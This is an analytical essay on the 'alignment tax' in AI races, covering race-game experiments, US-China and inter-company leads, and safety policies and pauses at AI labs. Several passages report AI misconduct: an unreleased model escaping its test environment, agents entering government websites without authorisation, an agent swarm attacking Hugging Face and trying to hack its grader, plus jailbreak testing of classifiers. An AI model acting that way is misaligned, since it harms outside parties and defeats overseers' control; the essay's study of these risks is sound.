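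Only the two OpenAI models played a version with three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30 percent in the middle and 33 percent in last place, which fits the prediction about laggards. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, with 63 percent in the lead and 50 percent in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that here, as among people, frequent unsafe play put companies in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe about 85 percent of the time whatever its position.

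Adding companies didn't steadily increase unsafe play. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16 percent with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. These figures are weak evidence against the prediction that more rivals make safety harder to sustain, because the round payoffs changed with the number of companies and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

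It's also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. This detailed test didn't include the seven models in the main comparison, which may have done better.

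The wording of the prompt strongly affected how the models played. In five of the seven models, the tests varied the executive's described attitude, and changing it from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. A company using such a model to plan its strategy could get almost any appetite for risk it asked for. The results are therefore better evidence of how these models respond to instructions than of how much alignment tax an AI adviser would recommend.

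### From a £2 prize to a real race

The money at stake in the human experiment was very small. For a pair who always played unsafe, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent cut each player's expected earnings from about 54p to 14p. People who ignored a 40p difference might well respond to a threat to their company or their life. The weak response to risk is therefore poor evidence that developers would ignore danger.

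The game also leaves out most of what makes an AI disaster frightening. A player who suffered a setback got nothing from the race, and a loser usually got only about 5 to 18 points. Disaster was therefore only slightly worse than losing, and developers in the break-even calculation accept the smallest taxes under that condition. A disaster that struck every player could make them more careful if it were much worse than losing, but not necessarily if it only wiped out their earnings in the game. Han and colleagues tested the second case in their model by letting an unsafe developer's setback also wipe out its safe rival's revenue. In short races the thresholds stayed the same, since a safe loser had almost nothing to lose. In long races, the risk at which conditionally safe play spreads rose from 25 to 50 percent, because being safe no longer protected a developer from its rival's setbacks.

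On the other hand, the player who took the risk in the experiment bore all the harm. A real company bears only part of the harm it does to the public, so it has less reason to be careful than the players had. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences matters more, so we can't use its 58 percent average rate of unsafe choices to estimate how often companies would make such choices.

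The way players respond to a rival's last move is more likely to carry over to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on anyone calculating the odds correctly. It suggests that developers may judge how large a tax is acceptable partly by what they see others accept. But the players saw every choice their rival made, correctly labelled as safe or unsafe, and companies rarely see each other's safety work so clearly.

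*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a richer game in which people play governments and AI companies over several hours. After 43 sessions, the facilitators recalled that companies typically emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. They also recalled that deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. Only 17 of the sessions had written records, and the designers built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Even so, players in this game, unlike those in the laboratory, could appear to accept the alignment tax while avoiding it.

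## The United States, China and the argument for a decisive lead

The rules of the laboratory game gave the whole prize to whoever finished ahead, but AI development has no such rule. People who expect a winner-take-all race rely on an argument about how a technological lead turns into power, and they usually apply it to the United States and China. The alignment tax such a race would allow depends on the size of the lead, which several organisations now try to measure.

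### How a modest lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of how a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage. It depends on AI that can do AI research. Once a system can design its own successor, each generation may arrive sooner than the one before. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, a leader that is a few months ahead finishes before its rival starts. In the break-even calculation, σ would then be very small, because even a short lead would decide the race.

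Many researchers expect slower progress, spread over many projects, with the runners-up never far behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could still come to dominate. Kokotajlo starts from Paul Christiano's prediction that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. According to Kokotajlo, there were several times in the past 300 years when the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

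A project could get that far ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo doubted that spies and leaks would speed up as much as research, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could dominate at 30 percent or more.

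The numbers are less precise than they appear. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut the lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of earlier progress. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. It would equal 30 years or more only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The original argument had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. A project with 100 secret discoveries is a year ahead if its field makes 100 a year, but only five weeks ahead if the field speeds up to 1,000 a year. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars on a slip road with a strong wind behind them. If the wind provides most of the acceleration, the gap between the cars grows slightly in metres but shrinks in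 seconds. The gap in seconds holds steady only if each car accelerates entirely under its own power, as when every project keeps all its discoveries to itself.

Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but still thought a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier technological revolutions. Kokotajlo thought a company that did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to gain one. One reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in discoveries rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. Either way, a month's delay gives up more discoveries when research is fast. If the leader's lead in discoveries stays the same size, fewer months of delay will therefore erase it near the finish than at the start.

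### Leaks, nuclear weapons and the missing finish line

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that a lead in AI doesn't last because knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. Competitors can also train their models on the outputs of a leader's models, which is called distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies did this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

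These cases mostly involve things the leader published or sold, so they provide less evidence about a company that stops releasing its best systems, as Kokotajlo expects the leaders to do. Such a company would still have to keep out thieves, who could wipe out most of its lead overnight by copying a finished model. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which means resisting the best-funded state hackers. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3.

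Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. A lead in compute resembles these cases more than a lead in algorithms does.

Even a lead that lasts may be too small to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Scott Alexander makes the same point about weapons in his Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. When the United States had nuclear bombs, its enemies had nothing comparable, but when it had stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes. Alexander expected AI to be like the stealth bomber unless it reached a point where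 it could improve itself extremely fast. If it did, developers would have no time to correct the system between levels, so misalignment would be at its most dangerous.

In the break-even calculation, a sudden takeoff makes σ small and q large. A clear leader that expects a sudden takeoff should therefore be willing to give up almost its whole lead for safety, while evenly matched rivals can sacrifice almost nothing unless each trusts the other to make sacrifices too.

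Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would give anyone a durable lead. They expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity, and think followers would soon catch up once their own systems started to improve themselves. Under steady exponential growth, a follower seven months behind would stay seven months behind, and the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's would stay the same. The ratio widens only if the growth rate itself keeps rising. Bostrom's account predicts that it would, at least for a while, so the disagreement is about how long the acceleration would continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion makes it harder for anyone to stay in control, and a project that loses control of its AI gains no advantage from it.

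Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. Many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, and Arbel and Tokson think even radically advanced AI might not be able to disable them. A country that can still retaliate doesn't have to submit. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could weaken deterrence, for example by locating submarines and missiles or attacking command systems with fast autonomous weapons. They present this as a danger of racing, since a state that feared losing its deterrent might strike first. It also means nobody can count on nuclear weapons to prevent domination. Nor do nuclear weapons protect against the route Kokotajlo has in mind, in which a company gains control of its own government through lobbying and activism.

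Arbel and Tokson's most general objection is that the race has no finish line. The space race ended with a landing on the Moon, but military AI will keep improving. A leader could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. A rival that saw this coming might attack the leader's data centres. Some strategists propose making that threat official, in a system called mutual assured AI malfunction, to deter countries from building superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow the race only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country do without large, visible data centres.

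If these objections are right, a country that delays for safety loses some temporary advantage but not its independence, so it can accept a much larger alignment tax. The objections seem strongest when the lead is a few months and progress is gradual, and are weaker when a secret project's AI suddenly begins to speed up its own development. Officials may act on the decisive-lead argument even if it is unsound. Arbel and Tokson quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

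### Alexander's calculation and the measured lead over China

If the race is as decisive as its supporters think, safety rules that used up a significant part of the American lead would matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Alexander estimates how much of the lead such rules would use up. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which Alexander equates with a lead of one to two years.

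The safety bills then under discussion, such as California's SB 53, would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. If testing costs a large company $25 million and training a future model costs at least $25 billion, the tests add at most 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity and delay bring the figure closer to 1 percent. A second round of rules might add another 1 percent. With both, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's could train one about 9.8 times as large.

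By Alexander's conversion, that shortens a lead of one to two years by three to six days. Allowing American chip sales to China would shorten it far more. Alexander cites an estimate that the sales could cut the American compute advantage to about two times, which would take 8 to 17 months off the lead.

Newer measurements broadly support the compute figure. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute traceable through customs and production records since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share even lower, at just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. These shares don't capture all the compute Chinese companies use, since those companies can legally rent many chips in data centres abroad. A sevenfold advantage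 amounts to a lead of about 17 months if compute doubles every six months, and about 26 months at the nine-month doubling time that Epoch AI estimates for new chips.

The lead in finished models is much shorter. Epoch AI, using a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, gets similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. It matched an Anthropic model only four months older in hacking and other cyber tasks. In April 2026 CAISI had tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind.

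A small percentage difference between models can represent months of work, though some comparisons suggest that the gap has closed. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models, from Stanford's AI Index. On Epoch's index, the best models gain about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lead is only about 8 points, or 5 percent of a score of 150.

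In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the top American models in tests of front-end coding, the part of software that users see. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes it as far behind in cyber exploits, although CAISI based its estimate of those skills on a single 41-task benchmark and gave it a wide margin of error. The Decoder also reports a British government estimate that openly released models were four to seven months behind. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described a possible gap of up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

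Estimates of the gap in months depend partly on the method used. Companies release models only every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model rarely matches the score of an earlier American one exactly. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing it with the next better American model understates the gap, that comparing it with the next worse one overstates it, and that comparing trend lines is probably best. Tests of released models also miss whatever each side has not released.

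Four to nine months is still a reasonable summary of the recent figures. Alexander expected the compute advantage to carry over to models, but the lead in models is less than half as long as the lead in compute. Leaks and distillation probably explain part of the difference. The conclusion about safety rules still holds with the shorter lead, because an extra 2 percent in training costs amounts to five to eight days, or 2 to 4 percent of a seven-month lead.

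Some safety measures could lengthen the lead. Alexander mentions rules on protecting models from theft, and tags that let governments track chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. If compute doubles every six months, losing a third of it would set a country back about three and a half months, which is many times the delay the safety bills would cause the United States.

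The calculation defines safety too narrowly. Publishing policies and running tests takes few resources, but it is only a small part of what making a superhuman system safe might require. If American companies had to give up half their research compute, the simple conversion gives a delay of six months, nearly all of the average lead in models. Alexander's figures therefore show that the lead could survive the 2025 bills, but not that it could survive a full alignment tax.

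### The much shorter leads between American companies

Companies also race each other, and the leading American ones are much closer together than the United States and China are. On the index kept by Epoch AI, Google took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later with o3. Google's margin over OpenAI's earlier model was about two points, or less than two months of progress at the usual rate.

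More recent results show no clear leader. In CAISI's tests from July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at building software exploits, by 57 percent to 41. GPT-5.5 was ahead on a set of hacking puzzles, by 71 percent to 66, and the two were nearly level at translating software between programming languages. Arbel and Tokson describe the companies as changing places on the leaderboards every month. A company could have a longer lead in unreleased systems, but it can't rely on that lead without seeing its rivals' systems.

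The break-even formula gives these limits, in months, if skipping safety carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and disaster is no worse than losing:

| Lead | σ = ¼ month | σ = 1 month | σ = 3 months | σ = 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months (Alexander's estimate) | 17.5 | 15.8 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 7 months (average lead in models) | 6.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 month | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
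| Level | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.0 |

A country that is seven months ahead will accept a safety measure that delays it by two months, however decisive the race is. A company that is one month ahead will accept the same measure only if σ is at least nine and a half months, which means that luck has to matter a great deal. The danger is the same in both races, but the delay uses up less than a third of the country's lead, while it puts the company a month behind.

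The rules in Alexander's calculation cause a delay short enough for almost everyone to accept. A company with a one-month lead will accept a delay of about ten days at any σ, and these rules cause about half that. For companies that are exactly level, though, even a five-day delay is too long if σ is below about 26 days.

A single company therefore can't rely on the American lead over China to slow down on its own. If it slows down by two months, other American companies overtake it long before any Chinese one does. If all American companies slow down by two months together, the gaps between them stay the same and only the lead over China shrinks. The seven-month row of the table applies to a tax on every American company, and the one-month row to a tax on one company alone. When a company says that it can't slow down because of China, competition from its nearest rivals is usually a better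 explanation.

### Spending a lead on safety

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in 2025, is built around a choice of this kind. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when its researchers find signs that its newest AI is misaligned. In one ending, the people in charge keep using the AI to protect their lead, and it eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, they shut it down and rebuild from an older, safer system, and the government gives OpenBrain the compute of its American rivals, much as a subsidy can create a lead in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

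The right choice depends heavily on how strong the signs of misalignment are. If σ is one month, a leader two months ahead should give up about 0.7 months for safety when it sees a 10 percent chance of disaster. At a 50 percent chance, it should give up 2.2 months, which is more than its whole lead. Both figures would be higher if disaster were worse than losing, as extinction surely is. People who agree completely about China could still disagree about whether to slow down, because they disagree about how likely the AI is to cause a disaster.

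Real proposals are meant to make such a choice possible in advance. Anthropic, in an essay with two scenarios for 2028, urges the United States and its allies to protect their lead in compute so that democracies can shape the rules for AI. The leader can accept a larger alignment tax if its lead is longer, but nothing obliges it to. Kokotajlo now favours reducing the need for a lead. In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed "AI 2040", a plan to delay superintelligence in which the United States and China are extremely open with each other about their AI research.

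If the two countries can't reach a deal, American companies could still agree to slow down together. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's gap is a poor guide to how long they could do so, because that depends on how fast Chinese developers would advance during the slowdown. Some of China's progress is home-grown, but some depends on American models and smuggled American chips, and that part would slow if the models stopped improving or the chips stopped arriving.

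A simple example, not taken from tilmanr and Schaeffer, shows how much copying could matter. Suppose half of China's progress comes from copying the American frontier. When American companies give up two months of progress, Chinese developers lose one month too, so the lead shrinks by only one month. The largest acceptable tax is therefore twice the figure in the table. If the American companies also stopped the copying, China would advance at half its former speed, and the American companies could slow to half speed indefinitely without losing any of their lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer say distillation is the channel that deserves most attention, because it may contribute a lot and companies can do something about it.

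These fractions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example also assumes that Chinese developers wouldn't respond by trying harder. Alexander mentions an argument that a larger American lead would cause China to prioritize chip production, but doesn't find it convincing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. That would apply to a country that seemed to be building its lead in order to dominate.

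The US lead in compute looks fairly safe for the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage at some point in the 2030s.

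The lead in models is less certain, and it is the lead a developer would give up to do alignment work. A successful theft could end it at any time. The measured lead is already shorter than the 12-month delay that still left a large risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. If AI greatly speeds up research everywhere, Kokotajlo's correction implies that the lead will shrink further in calendar time, even if no secrets get out.

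The same correction also implies that an early alignment tax reduces the lead less than a late one. If public discoveries drive most progress and research later becomes five times as fast, giving up a month of its own work today will put the leader at most about six days further back at the finish, whereas giving up a month at the finish will put it back the full month. But early delay also improves safety less, because developers can't yet study the systems that will be most dangerous. A leader that saves its whole lead for the last months gets more safety from each month of delay, provided that it still has the lead by then.

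## What AI companies have been willing to pay

AI companies have so far faced smaller choices than whether to give up a lead of several months. They have added safeguards that use compute, trained models in ways that can weaken their reasoning, and held back models they had planned to release. Researchers have measured some of these effects, so they can be compared with the break-even figures.

### Safeguards that became cheaper

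*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) measured the alignment tax of one safeguard at Anthropic. The classifiers are AI models that read a conversation with the company's chatbot, Claude, and block it if it turns to subjects such as making chemical weapons. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained the classifiers on the examples. They then tried 10,000 prompts designed to trick Claude into helping with forbidden subjects. The classifiers cut the share that worked from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased compute by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

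Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Eight months later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) described a version that adds much less compute, about 1 percent. A simple check of Claude's internal activity screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go to a classifier that uses more compute.

That difference could matter a great deal in a race. Suppose a company uses 40 percent of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research, and takes all the compute for its classifiers from research. If compute doubles every six months, the simple conversion gives a delay of about a month and a half for the first version and less than two days for the second. Evenly matched rivals who see a 10 percent chance of disaster would accept a delay of up to six days if σ is one month, so they would reject the first version and accept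 the second. In practice, a company can limit screening to its most capable models or pass the cost on to customers, so the first version probably caused a much shorter delay than this.

Safety training can reduce a model's performance by more than this. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model to refuse harmful requests, using two different sets of examples. Training on examples of careful reasoning about safety removed about half of the model's harmful answers but lowered its accuracy on mathematics and science tests by 7 percentage points. Training on examples with a very short thought followed by a refusal removed nearly all of the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points.

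No company would accept a loss of 31 points in a competitive market, but the loss seems to come from the method rather than from safety itself. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, got similar refusals with little damage to reasoning by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. OpenAI instead trains its reasoning models to think through the company's safety rules before they answer.

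### Delayed releases and paused training

Testing takes time as well as compute, and companies have been less consistent about allowing that time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, although testers of GPT-4 had been given months. But in August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing it.

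OpenAI announced another pause in late September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The following week it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release it in October (The Irish Times, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).

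A company that delays releasing a finished model loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. A company that pauses training loses some of its position in the race. OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. If a week without training sets a company back a full week, a company that is level with its rivals, sees a 10 percent chance of disaster and thinks disaster no worse than losing will accept the delay only if σ is at least five weeks. If it sees a 50 percent chance, a σ of about six days is enough.

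These pauses are some of the best evidence that a leading company will accept a real alignment tax without waiting for its rivals, but they came after accidents. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, while its executives called for faster testing. OpenAI seems to have changed its mind about the danger rather than about how much safety is worth.

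David Tan predicted that a warning shot wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. OpenAI's pauses count against the strongest form of that prediction, since the company slowed down before any government forced it to. The pauses don't show that the race as a whole slowed down, or that OpenAI would have paused for long if its rivals had kept going.

### Promises that depend on competitors

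A company can also say in advance what it would give up. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The first version allowed an exception because of competitors only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

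In October 2024 Anthropic added a wider exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It told Business Insider that this reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused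 alone, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in the July revision, version 3.4. TIME reported in February that Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. The company also promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

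That second promise is close to what the models predict for a highly decisive race, where only a leader gives up much for safety. The promise may have little effect in practice. The leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic could honestly conclude it wasn't the leader, and even if it were, a delay equal to its lead would be short.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is now "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on its own judgement of whether a release's benefits exceed its risks. He credits the earlier policy with results including stronger safeguards and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The promise to pause may therefore have influenced other companies even though Anthropic didn't keep it.

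Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is plausible, but it is overstated if each company adds its own danger. In Gan's model, a limit adopted by one lab still achieves more than a quarter of what it would if all three adopted it. But a company that believes it is the most careful developer also has the saviour premium as a reason to stay ahead.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed in a similar direction. The first version, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing models whose risk remained above a certain level after safeguards, and it made no exception for what competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe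 harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI's clause resembles the conditional strategy in the race game by Han and colleagues, where a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival, except that OpenAI promises to stay a little safer than the developer it is responding to. The clause also applies only after a release, which everybody can see. Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold, which outsiders usually can't check. As the models of secrecy showed, hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain, and a company that acts on suspicion could weaken its safeguards in response to a rival that hasn't weakened its own.

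### From a conditional pause to pacing

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. Amodei suggested that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be mainly between him and Hassabis, and they could reach an agreement.

We can't tell from such statements whether companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or in a game where trust is enough, since players in either would rather everyone held back. We would need to know what companies would do if their rivals had stopped and they could secretly continue, and nobody at Davos had to say.

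The same month, Amodei wrote in an essay that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he had changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown agents working together as a devoted group, attacking unrelated targets and trying to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

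Amodei wasn't the first to call for a slowdown. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for pacing automated AI research, according to the Washington think tank IFP. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described similar appeals from OpenAI three days before Amodei's essay came out. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

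Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. The other two depend on other companies and governments, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination between companies would need government support to be legal.

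So the only step Anthropic offered to take alone would slow it down very little, which fits the break-even calculation for a company with close rivals. The step could still be valuable, because outside evaluators could reassure competitors that a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic has been open about how much depends on its competitors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it published figures on how it allocates compute and how much of its research AI does, and said it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

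Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and thinks a coordinated strategy could provide it without sacrificing the American lead. But that lead is only seven months, so a year's delay by American companies would use it all up unless Chinese developers also slowed down, either by agreement or because they had less to copy. If they didn't, the second step could provide only part of the time Amodei wants.

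### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the companies made a promise together, though not to slow down. President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. 新京报's *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), a Beijing newspaper's account, lists four layers of control for companies that train or deploy frontier models:

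1. Internal controls and monitoring, including measures to stop models from breaking into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that keeps those controls working and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board that makes sure the company corrects every problem found.

The companies also agreed to watch for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord sets no limit on how fast anyone may advance and no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". In Gan's model, the accord doesn't change the pace of the race because it doesn't change what a lab gains from speed.

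The accord probably costs its signatories very little. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. The accord leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers, a race whose costs the public bears. Huang, however, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If Huang is right, there is no alignment tax, and the companies have no reason to resist stronger rules.

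Trump's remarks that day show that the leader of a country can believe in a winner-take-all race and a comfortable lead and still refuse to slow AI down for safety. He said the race with China would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". He said the United States was leading by a lot, promised never to stifle AI's growth, and asked why he would want to cooperate with China when his country was ahead. A front-runner that sees hardly any danger has little reason to give up any of its lead for safety, however large that lead is.

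### Limits that rise with safeguards

Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also argued that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones aren't left behind.

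They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. When a language model predicts the next word or part of a word, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better.

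Pachocki published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Publishing the results was therefore a small sacrifice. It could also make the race riskier if the companies turn out to be nearly level and the smallest lead decides who wins.

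How much the proposal would set a leader back depends on a detail that Altman and Brockman left open. If every lab had to wait at a threshold until the whole industry was ready, the leader's rivals would catch up there. If each lab could go on as soon as its own safeguards passed, good safety work would put a lab ahead. Suppose one lab reaches the threshold a month before its rival but still needs three months of safety work, while the rival will need only one when it gets there. The rival, having been more careful, would pass the threshold a month before the first lab, and its alignment tax would be negative.

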